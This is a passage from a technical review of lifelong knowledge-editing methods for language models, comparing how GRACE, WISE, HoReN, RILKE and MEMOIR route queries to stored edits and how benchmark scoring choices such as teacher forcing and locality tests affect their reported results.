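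If every vector is scaled to length 1, Euclidean distance ranks the keys in the same order as cosine similarity, because the squared distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ.

Fang and colleagues argue that the length of an activation vector mostly reflects a prompt's wording and token count, while its direction identifies the fact. They tested this by comparing matching rules on ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the same layer and the same average over the last 60% of tokens for each rule. The table shows each rule's generalization score.

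| Matching rule | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, as in GRACE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Cosine | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with HoReN's extra step | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Reliability and locality were at least 0.99 throughout. Ignoring vector length clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. Fang and colleagues say they kept the matching threshold fixed, but a Euclidean radius and a cosine threshold are in different units, so the cosine rule may have been looser. GRACE's radii also shrink when edits conflict, unlike a fixed cosine threshold.

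Cosine matching can score above 0.33 without an extra step. RILKE, the editor in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, uses the last token's hidden state at a middle layer as its key. Its threshold of 0.9 is stricter than HoReN's. After 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, RILKE scored 0.99 for reliability, 0.71 for generalization and 0.94 for locality. GRACE scored 0.46, 0.01 and 1.00 in the same test.

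RILKE also trains each edit to give the same output when random noise shifts the hidden state, so that the edit still works on the slightly different state a rewording produces. On a dataset of longer answers, leaving out this training lowered the similarity between the model's answers to reworded queries and the target text from 0.96 to 0.91 after 1,000 edits. RILKE's higher score than the cosine version of HoReN shows that cosine matching can exceed 0.33, but the two methods differ in layer, tokens and stored modules, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

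### HoReN's extra step

Before looking for a match, HoReN moves the query slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles. This step adapts the update rule of *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020). Hopfield networks are memory models that recover a stored pattern from a noisy version of it.

HoReN first scales the query q and all the keys k_i to length 1. It then gives each key a weight

w_i = exp(β q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(β q · k_j),

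where a larger β concentrates the weight on the closest keys. The weighted average of the keys, scaled back to length 1, is a vector m. The new query is

q′ = (1 − γ) q + γ m, scaled to length 1.

Fang and colleagues set β = 20 and γ = 0.1, and call the step damped because the query keeps nine tenths of the weight. HoReN takes one such step, finds the key with the highest cosine similarity to q′, and uses that key's edit if the similarity exceeds a threshold c. Fang and colleagues used the same β and γ for all seven models they tested but chose c separately for each, with 0.85 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B.

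When a query matches a stored edit, HoReN adds a trained vector to the layer's output, whereas GRACE replaces the output. When Fang and colleagues stored a rank-4 LoRA block for each edit instead of a vector, no metric changed by more than 0.01. HoReN's accuracy on ZsRE therefore seems to depend more on finding the right entry than on what the entry contains.

HoReN also has simpler rules than GRACE for adding edits. If a new edit matches an existing entry with the same answer, HoReN trains that entry further. Otherwise it creates a new entry without shrinking any existing key's range.

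### Is the step more than a lower threshold?

Suppose a rewording has a cosine of 0.82 with its own edit's key, just short of the threshold of 0.85, and that this key gets nearly all the weight. Then m is almost equal to the key, and the cosine after the step is

(0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1) / √(0.81 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.09 × 0.82) = 0.838 / 0.984 = 0.852.

The rewording now passes. Here the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.85 to about 0.82. This figure follows from Fang and colleagues' formulas and settings, though they don't give the calculation.

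The formulas also limit how far one step can turn a query, whatever the keys are. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to one of length 0.9 can turn it by at most about 6.4 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.1/0.9. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to 31.8 degrees, so any query that passes after the step must have started within 38.2 degrees of the key it matched, a cosine of at least 0.786.

A plain cosine threshold of 0.786 would therefore accept every query that HoReN accepts at 0.85. It might also accept many unrelated queries, but the ablation can't show this because it used the same threshold with and without the Hopfield step. Fang and colleagues had apparently chosen that threshold for the full version of HoReN, which puts plain cosine matching at a disadvantage. The ablation did not test a range of thresholds for plain cosine matching. If one of them gave a generalization of about 0.93 with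 a locality of 0.99, the Hopfield step would be unnecessary on ZsRE.

The same limit makes the reported gain look surprisingly large. For generalization to rise from 0.33 to 0.93, roughly 60% of rewordings must have had cosines between 0.786 and 0.85. That is possible if the cosines cluster tightly, and a histogram of them would help check this. Fang and colleagues don't explain why generalization rises with the number of edits when HoReN uses the step but falls when it doesn't.

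They justify the step by arguing that it affects rewordings and unrelated questions differently. A rewording resembles one key much more than the others, so most of the weight goes to that key. An unrelated question resembles all the keys to about the same degree, so the weights are nearly equal and, they say, the query barely moves.

This depends on how many keys there are. With 1,000 keys, a key whose cosine is 0.2 higher than all the others gets only about 5% of the weight, and it needs a lead of about 0.35 to get half. A typical rewording may therefore move towards a mixture of many keys, which usually raises its cosine with the key of the edit it rewords by less than in the example above.

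Flat weights don't make the step smaller, because HoReN scales the average back to length 1 before adding it. An unrelated question is safe mainly because it starts far from the threshold. If the question has a cosine of 0.50 with every key, and the keys have cosines of 0.50 with one another, the step raises its highest cosine with any key only to about 0.54.

### Repeating the step

Repeating the step also matches unrelated questions to stored edits. The middle column of the next table extends the one-key calculation to find the lowest starting cosine that would pass a threshold of 0.85. The last column gives the locality that Fang and colleagues measured on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the figures for two or more steps read from a plot.

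| Steps | Lowest starting cosine that passes | Measured locality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.78 | About 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.68 | About 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.38 | About 0.07 |

Each step brings the query closer to the keys while the threshold stays fixed, so after eight steps even a query that barely resembles any edit can pass. Measured locality falls as it would if each step lowered the effective threshold. Generalization was highest with one to four steps, so extra steps did not help reworded queries enough to make up for the lost locality.

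Fang and colleagues' theory leads to the same conclusion. They define an energy for each query:

E(q) = ½ ||q||² − (1/β) log Σ exp(β q · k_i)

Without damping or rescaling, each update lowers this energy by at least half the squared distance that the query moves. The query provably settles, eventually, at a weighted average of the stored keys. This holds for every query, so running the updates until they converge would also bring queries unrelated to any edit in among the keys.

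The theory is less informative about the single damped step that HoReN uses. Fang and colleagues prove that at least one of the first M undamped updates moves the query by no more than 2/√M. With M = 1 this limit is 2, but a query of length 1 can't move farther than that anyway, because the average of the keys has length at most 1. They acknowledge this gap between their proofs and the deployed method.

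### Crowded keys and missing normalization

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* shows that one Hopfield update retrieves a stored pattern with very little error when that pattern is well separated from the others. *Hopular* (2022) explains that when patterns are similar, the update settles on an average of them instead.

This can make HoReN choose the wrong edit. Suppose a rewording has a cosine of 0.84 with the correct key and 0.83 with each of 20 nearly identical keys about a neighbouring fact, and that those 20 keys have a cosine of 0.6 with the correct key. The 20 keys together get about 94% of the weight. After the step, the rewording's cosine is 0.83 with the correct key and 0.86 with the others, so HoReN retrieves one of the wrong edits. Plain cosine matching with a threshold of 0.85 would have used no edit, and with a threshold of 0.82 it would have chosen the right one.

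Real keys are rarely that close together on ZsRE. They are more likely to be that close on WikiBigEdit, where HoReN's locality was much lower, but Fang and colleagues don't report how often the step changed which edit ranked first.

In a test of the step without scaling the vectors to length 1, reliability was 0.96, generalization 0.75 and locality 0.07 after 1,000 edits. After only 100 edits, generalization was slightly higher than in the normal version (0.92 against 0.88), but locality was already down to 0.08.

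They attribute the collapse to long vectors that make unrelated queries match stored keys. A long key can have a large dot product with almost any query, and multiplying that product by 20 before the softmax can give the key nearly all the weight.

The threshold could also explain the failure without normalization. If that version still compared dot products with 0.85, as the published algorithm would, nearly any query could pass even without the Hopfield step, because two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of only 0.1 have a dot product of 10. The test shows that HoReN's Hopfield step needs normalized vectors, but not why it fails without them.

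### MEMOIR's overlapping masks

*MEMOIR*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, compares a query with stored edits by counting shared neurons instead of measuring the angle between two vectors. Its router identifies the neurons that are unusually active on a prompt and finds the edit with the most similar set. An edit's set also determines where MEMOIR stores it.

MEMOIR leaves the original value matrix W_0 alone and adds a second matrix of the same size, W_m, which starts at zero. If a holds the neuron activations that enter the layer and M is a mask of zeros and ones, the output is

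W_0 a + W_m (M ⊙ a).

Here a multiplies the matrices from the right, so each neuron corresponds to a column of W_m. A zero in the mask switches off that column, and training doesn't change it. WISE draws its masks at random, but MEMOIR computes one from each prompt:

1. Average the activations over all the tokens in the prompt.
2. Subtract the average activations of 100 unrelated prompts, which removes neurons that are active on almost everything.
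3. Select the k neurons with the highest remaining values.
4. Shuffle their positions using a random permutation that stays the same for all prompts.

In LLaMA-3-8B, MEMOIR selects the k = 4,096 most active of 14,336 neurons and shuffles their positions. The shuffle keeps MEMOIR from writing every edit into the columns of the most active neurons, where small weight changes have large effects and many edits would interfere with each other. The shuffle doesn't affect matching, because two prompts that share 2,000 top neurons still share 2,000 positions after it.

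MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. For a new prompt x, it finds the stored mask that differs from the prompt's own mask in the fewest positions and calculates the overlap

R(x) = (number of positions that both masks select) / k.

If R(x) is at least a threshold τ, MEMOIR adds the output of W_m, using the stored edit's mask. Otherwise, it uses only W_0. The threshold is 0.4 for LLaMA-3 and Mistral, 0.45 for GPT-J and 0.46 for LLaMA-2.

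In a small example with eight neurons and k = 3, the Berkner Island question most strongly activates neurons 1, 3 and 5, its rewording 1, 3 and 8, and the golden boot question 2, 3 and 6. The rewording's overlap with the edit is 2/3, which is above the threshold of 0.4. The golden boot question's overlap is 1/3, so it goes to the main memory. MEMOIR then applies the edited question's mask to the rewording, so that it uses all three columns that hold the edit, including column 5, which its own mask would have missed.

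Masks discard most information about length, since they record which neurons are most active but not how active they are. They also lose some information about direction, because a neuron just above the cutoff counts as much as the most active one.

Two random masks in LLaMA-3-8B would overlap by 4,096/14,336, or about 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.006. A threshold of 0.4 is so far above this that chance would almost never produce a false match, even with thousands of edits. ELDER's 24-bit codes are much easier to match by chance. Real prompts overlap more than random masks do because they share vocabulary and grammar. Still, in the *MEMOIR* experiments, edited questions, rewordings and unrelated questions formed separate peaks when plotted by overlap.

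### What happens to MEMOIR as edits accumulate

The next table gives MEMOIR's results on ZsRE with LLaMA-3-8B, together with the generalization scores of WISE and GRACE from the same tests.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | WISE generalization | GRACE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
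| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 7,000 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 15,000 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

After 1,000 edits, generalization was 0.89 on Mistral-7B and 0.90 on LLaMA-2-7B, with locality of 1.00 on both.

These figures suggest that MEMOIR loses more edits in storage than in routing. The layers below the memory never change, so an edited question produces exactly the mask that MEMOIR stored for it. The router therefore finds the right edit unless two edits have the same mask, so the fall in reliability to 0.87 must come from the memory's weights.

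With a single edit, the average result for rewordings across 1,000 separate experiments rounds to 1.00, so almost every rewording must have passed the threshold. Storing more edits can't reduce a rewording's overlap with its own edit, so failures that appear as edits are added must come from matching a different edit or from damage to the stored edit itself. With only ten edits, few rewordings would resemble another edit more than their own, so the first drop, from 1.00 to 0.89, is probably mostly due to damage.

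Such damage is likely because the masks share columns. Each edit uses 29% of the columns, so after 1,000 edits the average column has been used in about 286 of them. Masks still keep edits more separate than training the whole matrix would. MEMOIR's accuracy on its first 100 edits was still close to 0.90 after all 1,000. AlphaEdit, which edits the original weights but tries to avoid directions that existing knowledge uses, scored 0.71 on its first 100.

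MEMOIR also did well at correcting sentences in generated biographies, a task that includes no rewordings. After 600 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, its perplexity on the corrected text was 1.25, compared with 3.20 for WISE (a perfect score is 1).

Harder kinds of generalization improved much less. One test on GPT-J checked whether an edit about a person or organisation helped the model predict other text about the same subject. After 75 edits, MEMOIR succeeded in 38% of cases, WISE in 37% and the unedited model in 21%. On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of edits, MEMOIR's reliability after 100 edits was 0.98, but it correctly answered only 20% of the questions whose answers followed logically from an edit.

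RippleEdits also includes questions about an edited subject's other properties, which the edit should not change. MEMOIR answered 59% of these correctly, AlphaEdit 46% and WISE 6%. Because MEMOIR averages over the whole prompt, questions about the same subject could easily have overlapping masks, so some of its errors may be false matches. But the original model may not have known all the answers, and *MEMOIR* doesn't report the original model's score on these questions.

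### Which parts of MEMOIR matter

The *MEMOIR* ablations separate matching from storage better than most. They used 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B.

| Version | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| No shuffling | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random mask tied to the exact input | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Random mask each time | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
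| No matching with stored masks | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

A random mask tied to the exact input stores edits as well as the full MEMOIR method. But any change in wording produces an unrelated mask, and generalization falls to 0.31, about the same as when MEMOIR chooses masks completely at random. This is strong evidence that MEMOIR recognises rewordings by the similarity between masks.

The last row shows results without the router, with each prompt's own mask applied to the memory. Locality drops because unrelated questions now use the memory too. Generalization drops only to 0.77 because a rewording's own mask covers many of the columns that hold its edit. The sparse memory therefore does some routing by itself, and replacing the rewording's mask with the edit's raises generalization by eight points.

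Subtracting the average of unrelated prompts matters much less. Without that step, reliability was 0.92, while generalization and locality did not change.

The number of active neurons, k, also affects both storage and matching. If k is too small, an edit has too little room and masks are less informative, while if it is too large, edits overwrite one another and all masks start to look alike. The expected overlap between two random masks is k/14,336, which reaches 0.4 at about 5,700 neurons. If the matching threshold stayed at 0.4 in this test, nearly every unrelated question would have matched beyond that point. *MEMOIR* doesn't mention adjusting the threshold, so part of the locality lost at high k may come from a threshold that was too low.

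### What each rule stores and how it fails

The sizes below are for LLaMA-3-8B or LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Editor | Stored for each edit | Accepts a query if | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | A key, a value vector, a radius and an answer, unless edits share an entry | Its distance from the nearest key is below that key's radius | Misses rewordings whose vectors differ in length; conflicts shrink the radii |
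| RILKE | A key and a small module, which similar edits can share | Its highest cosine exceeds 0.9 | Misses rewordings just below the threshold |
| HoReN | A key and a value vector | Its highest cosine after one step exceeds 0.80 or 0.85 | Picks neighbouring facts where keys are crowded |
| MEMOIR | A mask of 14,336 bits, plus changes to a shared matrix | Its highest mask overlap is at least 0.4 | Edits damage one another in shared columns; questions about the same subject may match |

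HoReN adds about 4,100 trained numbers per edit. Fang and colleagues estimate that counting the keys would roughly double this. But if the keys are the activations entering the value matrix, as they describe, each key has 14,336 numbers, and the total is about 4.5 times the trained numbers alone. At 16 bits per number, such a key takes 16 times as much space as a MEMOIR mask. But MEMOIR also needs an extra matrix of 58.7 million numbers, however few edits it holds.

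The two designs also differ in how completely they can remove an edit. Deleting an entry from HoReN removes both its key and its value. Deleting a mask from MEMOIR stops the router from finding the edit but leaves the edit's changes in W_m, in columns that hundreds of other edits may also use.

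## How do the routers compare, and what do the tests measure?

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each group picks its own model, dataset and way of scoring answers. Two groups have each tested several editors under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues compared WISE with GRACE in 2024, and Fang and colleagues compared both with HoReN in 2026. Each group had designed the editor that won its tests.

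### Tests that match model, data and scoring

The 2024 comparison used 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. The table also includes FT-EWC, which has no router and fine-tunes the original weights, penalising changes to those that mattered for earlier edits.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| FT-EWC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

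GRACE scores higher than WISE on the edited questions but far lower on rewordings of them. FT-EWC nearly equals WISE on both but changes most unrelated answers, so at this scale WISE's separate memory mainly helps by preserving those answers (locality). On Mistral-7B, WISE scored 0.70 on edited questions, 0.67 on rewordings and 1.00 on locality, while GRACE scored 1.00, 0.02 and 1.00.

Wang and colleagues ran all the editors themselves. WISE and GRACE both worked on layer 27 and received edits one at a time. Every editor received the random prefixes that WISE uses in training. GRACE kept its published learning rate.

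Fang and colleagues also used ZsRE, but with LLaMA-3.1-8B and up to 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit and UltraEdit change the original weights and have no router. Each cell shows the score after 1,000 edits, then after 10,000.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.62 → 0.37 | 0.59 → 0.36 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| HoReN | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
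| AlphaEdit | 0.97 → 0.21 | 0.92 → 0.17 | 0.74 → 0.02 |
| UltraEdit | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.54 → 0.42 |

GRACE, WISE and HoReN all edited layer 29. WISE used its published margins, 70 training steps and an activation ratio of 0.88. GRACE started with a radius of 1. For each model, Fang and colleagues chose HoReN's matching threshold and the share of tokens to average. This gives HoReN some advantage over editors that used their published settings. More tuning might have helped WISE, but probably not GRACE, whose generalization on LLaMA-2-7B had stayed low at every starting radius tested.

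Fang and colleagues then tested HoReN with up to 50,000 edits on the same model. The standard ZsRE test set is too small for that, so they drew the edits from a pool of 75,658 questions, taken partly from ZsRE's training set. Reliability stayed above 0.99 and generalization above 0.91, but locality fell to 0.89. HoReN changes nothing when no key matches, so at least 11% of the unrelated questions must have matched an edit. Every new key adds a region in which an unrelated question can match, even though, as Fang and colleagues argue, new entries don't move the boundaries around old ones.

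Averaging the metrics differently can also reverse a ranking. At 10,000 edits, the simple average is 0.68 for GRACE and 0.57 for WISE. Fang and colleagues use the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, which falls sharply when any score is near zero. By that measure, WISE scores 0.51 and GRACE scores 0.38. GRACE is the better choice if users repeat the edited questions word for word, and WISE is better if they rarely do.

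LadderEdit doesn't belong in these tables because Yu and colleagues gave it the right LoRA block for each question, so it couldn't make routing errors.

### Is the failure "fundamentally a routing problem"?

Fang and colleagues use that phrase for side-memory editors in general, and it fits GRACE well. GRACE answers nearly all the edited questions, so its table holds the edits, but its low generalization means that rewordings don't retrieve them. HoReN keeps the table and mainly changes the matching, and most rewordings then succeed.

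WISE's scores on edited questions and their rewordings fall together. Judging by GRACE's scores on rewordings, a missed question in this test probably scores about 0.05, so WISE's 0.37 at 10,000 edits would mean that about a third of the edits still work. Later training may have overwritten the rest, or they may still be in the side memory but no longer selected by the router. In the WISE group's own test with perfect routing, on LLaMA-2-7B, storage caused more loss than routing at 3,000 edits.

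Results on other models suggest that the cause varies. These are WISE's scores in Fang and colleagues' tests at 2,000 and 10,000 edits.

| Model | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.21 | 0.28 → 0.20 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.11 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Qwen-SEA-LION-32B | 0.64 → 0.57 | 0.59 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

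On Qwen2.5-7B, WISE scored 0.63 for reliability and 0.60 for locality after 1,000 edits. After 2,000, reliability had halved and locality had risen to 0.81. Both changes would occur if the router sent more questions of every kind to the main memory, so a plausible cause is that it failed to match some questions to their edits. For example, merging shards could have lowered activation gaps below the threshold.

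The result for GPT-OSS-20B is almost the reverse. A locality of 0.08 means that at least 92% of unrelated questions reached the side memory. The router is therefore unlikely to have blocked many edited questions, yet reliability was only 0.14, so the side memory must have held few usable edits. Fang and colleagues had placed it in an attention step on this model, and WISE's design may not work there.

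WISE kept the most edits on the 32-billion-parameter model, where its side matrix has 131 million numbers, compared with 59 million on LLaMA-3.1-8B. If storage is the limit, the larger matrix would explain this result, since the number of edits was the same. But a larger model may also be easier to edit.

HoReN reproduces long answers poorly even when its router has an exact match. Fang and colleagues tested it on UnKE, a dataset whose target answers run to several sentences. They used ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in order, with 1 for a perfect match. After 500 edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, HoReN scored 0.38 on the original questions and 0.34 on rewordings. An original question starts at its own key, and one Hopfield step can't turn it far enough to miss the threshold, so most of the shortfall probably comes from using one stored vector to produce a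 whole passage.

GRACE has the same difficulty. In the WISE group's test on generated biographies, which has no rewordings, GRACE's perplexity (lower is better) after 600 edits to LLaMA-2-7B was 9.34, compared with 3.12 for WISE and 27.4 before editing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the few numbers GRACE trains per edit can't fit such long texts, a problem that better routing would not fix.

So the routing claim holds for GRACE on short answers. Determining how much of WISE's loss at 10,000 edits is due to the router would require either counting how many edited questions reach the side memory or testing WISE with perfect routing.

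### Why GRACE scores 0.33 in one paper and 0.05 in another

After 1,000 ZsRE edits, GRACE's generalization was 0.33 in Chen and colleagues' RECIPE experiments and 0.05 in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different models and scored generalization differently, and the difference in scoring can account for most of the gap.

Many editing papers evaluate models with teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model once, and reads its prediction at each position. The model therefore predicts each answer token from the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have generated different ones.

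Suppose the unedited model would answer the Berkner Island question with "Antarctica", and the edit's target is "South America", which we count as two tokens. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong. It then receives "South" and will probably predict "America", so it scores 0.5 for an answer it would not have given. If the model has to continue from its own first token, it scores 0.

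Fang and colleagues let the model generate from its own previous tokens, stop it at the target's length and count the matching tokens. An answer that starts differently usually scores zero, so a missed rewording earns very little credit. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they used teacher forcing, but for GRACE they followed the settings of EasyEdit, a widely used editing toolkit. Their unedited LLaMA-2-7B averaged 26.1% on rewordings across three datasets, which suggests partial credit because it is too high for whole-answer scoring. Li and colleagues scored whole answers and measured 0.25% for the same model on ZsRE.

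To see what a score implies about routing, let b be the unedited model's score, s the score of a rewording that reaches its edit, and h the share of rewordings that do. If the rest go to the main memory, generalization is

G = h · s + (1 − h) · b, which gives h = (G − b) / (s − b).

GRACE's generalization in the RECIPE experiments averages 25.5% over the three datasets, just below the unedited model's 26.1%, which puts h at about zero. GRACE may therefore have recognised almost none of the rewordings when it scored 0.33 on ZsRE, as in the test where it scored 0.05, so the 0.33 is not evidence that it recognised a third of them.

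For WISE on LLaMA-2-7B, b is 0.36, and reliability can stand in for s. With one edit, h is (0.92 − 0.36)/(0.98 − 0.36), or 0.90. With 1,000 edits, it is (0.72 − 0.36)/(0.77 − 0.36), or 0.88. WISE's accuracy fell on both the edited questions and their rewordings, so the rewordings did almost as well relative to the edited questions after 1,000 edits as after one. The estimate assumes that the unedited model is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

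In the WISE experiments, GRACE scored 0.08, below the unedited model's 0.36. The formula can't explain this low score, which may come from matches to the wrong edit. The same seems to happen on Mistral-7B, where Wang and colleagues measured 0.02 for GRACE and the unedited model scored 0.39.

GRACE's reliability also fell unusually fast in the RECIPE experiments, from 99% after one edit to 52% after ten and 42% after 1,000. Other groups found 93% or more on LLaMA models of similar size. A question repeated exactly has the same hidden state as its stored key, so ten edits should not be enough to break the lookup. Chen and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a difference in how the code applies GRACE seems more likely than a difference in routing. The low scores make GRACE a weak baseline in that comparison.

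### What changes when the model answers freely

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual scoring with a procedure closer to real use. This "real-world" procedure puts an instruction or other context before the question, lets the model write an answer until it reaches a normal stopping point, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right. The table gives results for single ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, with the usual score first and the real-world score second.

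| Editor | Reliability | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.32 → 0.03 |
| WISE | 1.00 → 0.14 | 0.97 → 0.08 |
| ROME | 0.96 → 0.74 | 0.81 → 0.66 |

Yang and colleagues found that GRACE and WISE mostly failed because the model gave the right answer and then went on to write something false. The usual scoring misses this because it cuts the output off at the length of the target. Most of the drop therefore comes from a failure to stop, and is weak evidence about which memory the router chose. Crowded keys and overwritten edits can't explain the drop, because only one edit was in place. Training each edit to end its answer might recover much of the loss.

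One of their controlled tests bears on routing. On LLaMA-3-8B, they changed only the text before the question, keeping teacher forcing and the usual scoring. GRACE's reliability fell from 0.998 to 0.412, while WISE's fell from 0.908 to 0.838 and ROME's from 0.985 to 0.930. Under this scoring, GRACE gets close to 0.412 on rewordings that it misses. The added text changes the last token's hidden state, so the question apparently no longer falls within the radius of its own key.

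GRACE can miss an edit when instructions or earlier messages come before the question, even if the user repeats the edited question exactly. This is a serious weakness for a deployed system, because chat applications routinely add such text. WISE trains on random prefixes, which may be why added context affects it less. Benchmarks that store and test bare questions don't reveal this difference.

Yang and colleagues also made edits in sequence, and after 1,000 edits the editors' average success under real-world scoring was only about 10%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise treats generation from the model's own tokens as a core metric. It warns that editors which change weights aggressively can score well under teacher forcing but much worse when the model generates freely.

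### Locality when the unrelated question looks like an edit

ZsRE's locality questions seldom resemble the edits, so an editor can score 1.00 on locality even if its router matches inputs to edits too loosely. Thede and colleagues, who include GRACE's lead author, chose WikiBigEdit's locality questions to resemble its edits. Before editing, the models they examined failed on 82% of the edit questions on average, so if a router misses a match, the model is less likely to answer correctly from what it already knew.

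Fang and colleagues ran HoReN and AlphaEdit on this dataset with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

| Edits | HoReN reliability | HoReN generalization | HoReN locality | AlphaEdit locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

A locality of 0.65 means that at least 35% of the unrelated questions matched an edit. The share may be higher, because some false matches leave part of the answer unchanged.

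Most of the drop in locality has already happened at 500 edits, and going to 3,000 edits lowers it by only another five points. Many unrelated questions probably match the specific edit they were written to resemble, which could happen with only one edit in the table. If false matches came mainly from a crowded table, they should increase much more as the table grows.

HoReN's threshold may also be too loose for these questions, since Fang and colleagues kept it fixed across datasets and ran their published ablations on ZsRE. Without results at several thresholds, it is hard to tell how well HoReN's keys separate WikiBigEdit's near misses from its rewordings.

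GRACE, by contrast, matches almost nothing except the exact question in an edit, which prevents false matches on similar questions but also limits generalization. In the LadderEdit tests on WikiBigEdit, it had perfect locality but a generalization score of only 0.28.

Fang and colleagues also compared four side-memory editors on both datasets, with 1,000 edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each cell lists reliability first and generalization second.

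| Editor | ZsRE | WikiBigEdit |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.83, 0.05 | 0.63, 0.07 |
| WISE | 0.49, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.38 |
| REPAIR | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.54 |
| HoReN | 0.94, 0.79 | 0.96, 0.79 |

WISE's generalization is two points below its reliability on ZsRE but nine points below on WikiBigEdit. WikiBigEdit's rewordings come from a language model and may vary more than ZsRE's back-translations, so WISE's ZsRE scores probably overstate how well it handles rewordings, as well as its locality. HoReN leads on both reliability and generalization, but this comparison leaves out locality, on which it does poorly, so it is still unclear whether WISE or REPAIR would reject WikiBigEdit's near misses better than HoReN does.

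Thede and colleagues used the benchmark to compare lifelong editors, including WISE, with two simpler ways of updating a model. One was retrieval augmentation, which stores facts as text and adds relevant ones to the prompt. The other was continual fine-tuning, with the resulting models merged. They found that editors transferred poorly to updates at this scale, and that both simpler approaches could do better even on the goals stated in editing papers.

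Retrieval augmentation still has a routing problem because it has to find the right fact. But it can use a text encoder for the search, and the model reads the retrieved fact alongside the question, so it may ignore a fact about the wrong subject. A GRACE match replaces the layer's output whether or not the edit is relevant. Thede and colleagues note that the drawbacks of retrieval augmentation include slower inference and weak results on questions that combine several facts.

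WikiBigEdit also contains harder generalization tests that router papers could use. Some questions are written in the voice of a character, such as a detective or a pirate, but keep the same subject and relation. Others require two edited facts and don't name the entity that connects them. A key that averages the end of the prompt could fail on the first kind if the character's phrasing comes last. A router that picks a single edit can't supply both facts for the second kind.

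### Memory and speed

HoReN adds fewer numbers than WISE at 1,000 edits but answers more slowly. Fang and colleagues measured both on ZsRE.

| Editor | Added parameters, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Inference time | Added parameters, Qwen-SEA-LION-32B | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 58.7 million | 30 ms | 131.1 million | 80 ms |
| GRACE | 4.1 million | 100 ms | 5.1 million | 330 ms |
| HoReN | 4.1 million | 100 ms | 5.1 million | 330 ms |

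On LLaMA-3.1-8B, WISE, GRACE and HoReN each took about 1.7 seconds per edit. On the larger model, WISE took 17.4 seconds, while GRACE and HoReN each took about 4.8.

The parameter counts for GRACE and HoReN leave out the keys. Using these counts, Fang and colleagues estimate that HoReN starts to use more memory than WISE at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. If the keys are included and each has 14,336 numbers, HoReN passes WISE at only about 3,200 edits. At 50,000 edits it would hold about 920 million numbers, more than a tenth of the model's size. Compressing the keys would therefore save more memory than compressing the values.

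Whether WISE stays a fixed size also depends on its settings. Fang and colleagues list settings that merge every 1,000 edits and turn retrieval on. If this keeps a separate side matrix after each merge, 10,000 edits would require ten matrices, or 587 million numbers in total. In the original WISE experiments, Wang and colleagues found that keeping separate memories slowed inference by about 7% after 3,000 edits, compared with about 3% for the merged version.

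Storing a LoRA block for each edit takes far more space than either. LadderEdit uses 19 GB for 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, or 1.9 MB per edit, which is about 50 times the size of a HoReN key and value stored at 16 bits per number.

Most of the extra 70 milliseconds that GRACE and HoReN take at inference probably comes from how their code implements key lookup, not from the amount of computation lookup requires. Comparing one query with 1,000 keys takes about 14 million multiplications, less than 0.2% of the roughly 8 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs for each token.

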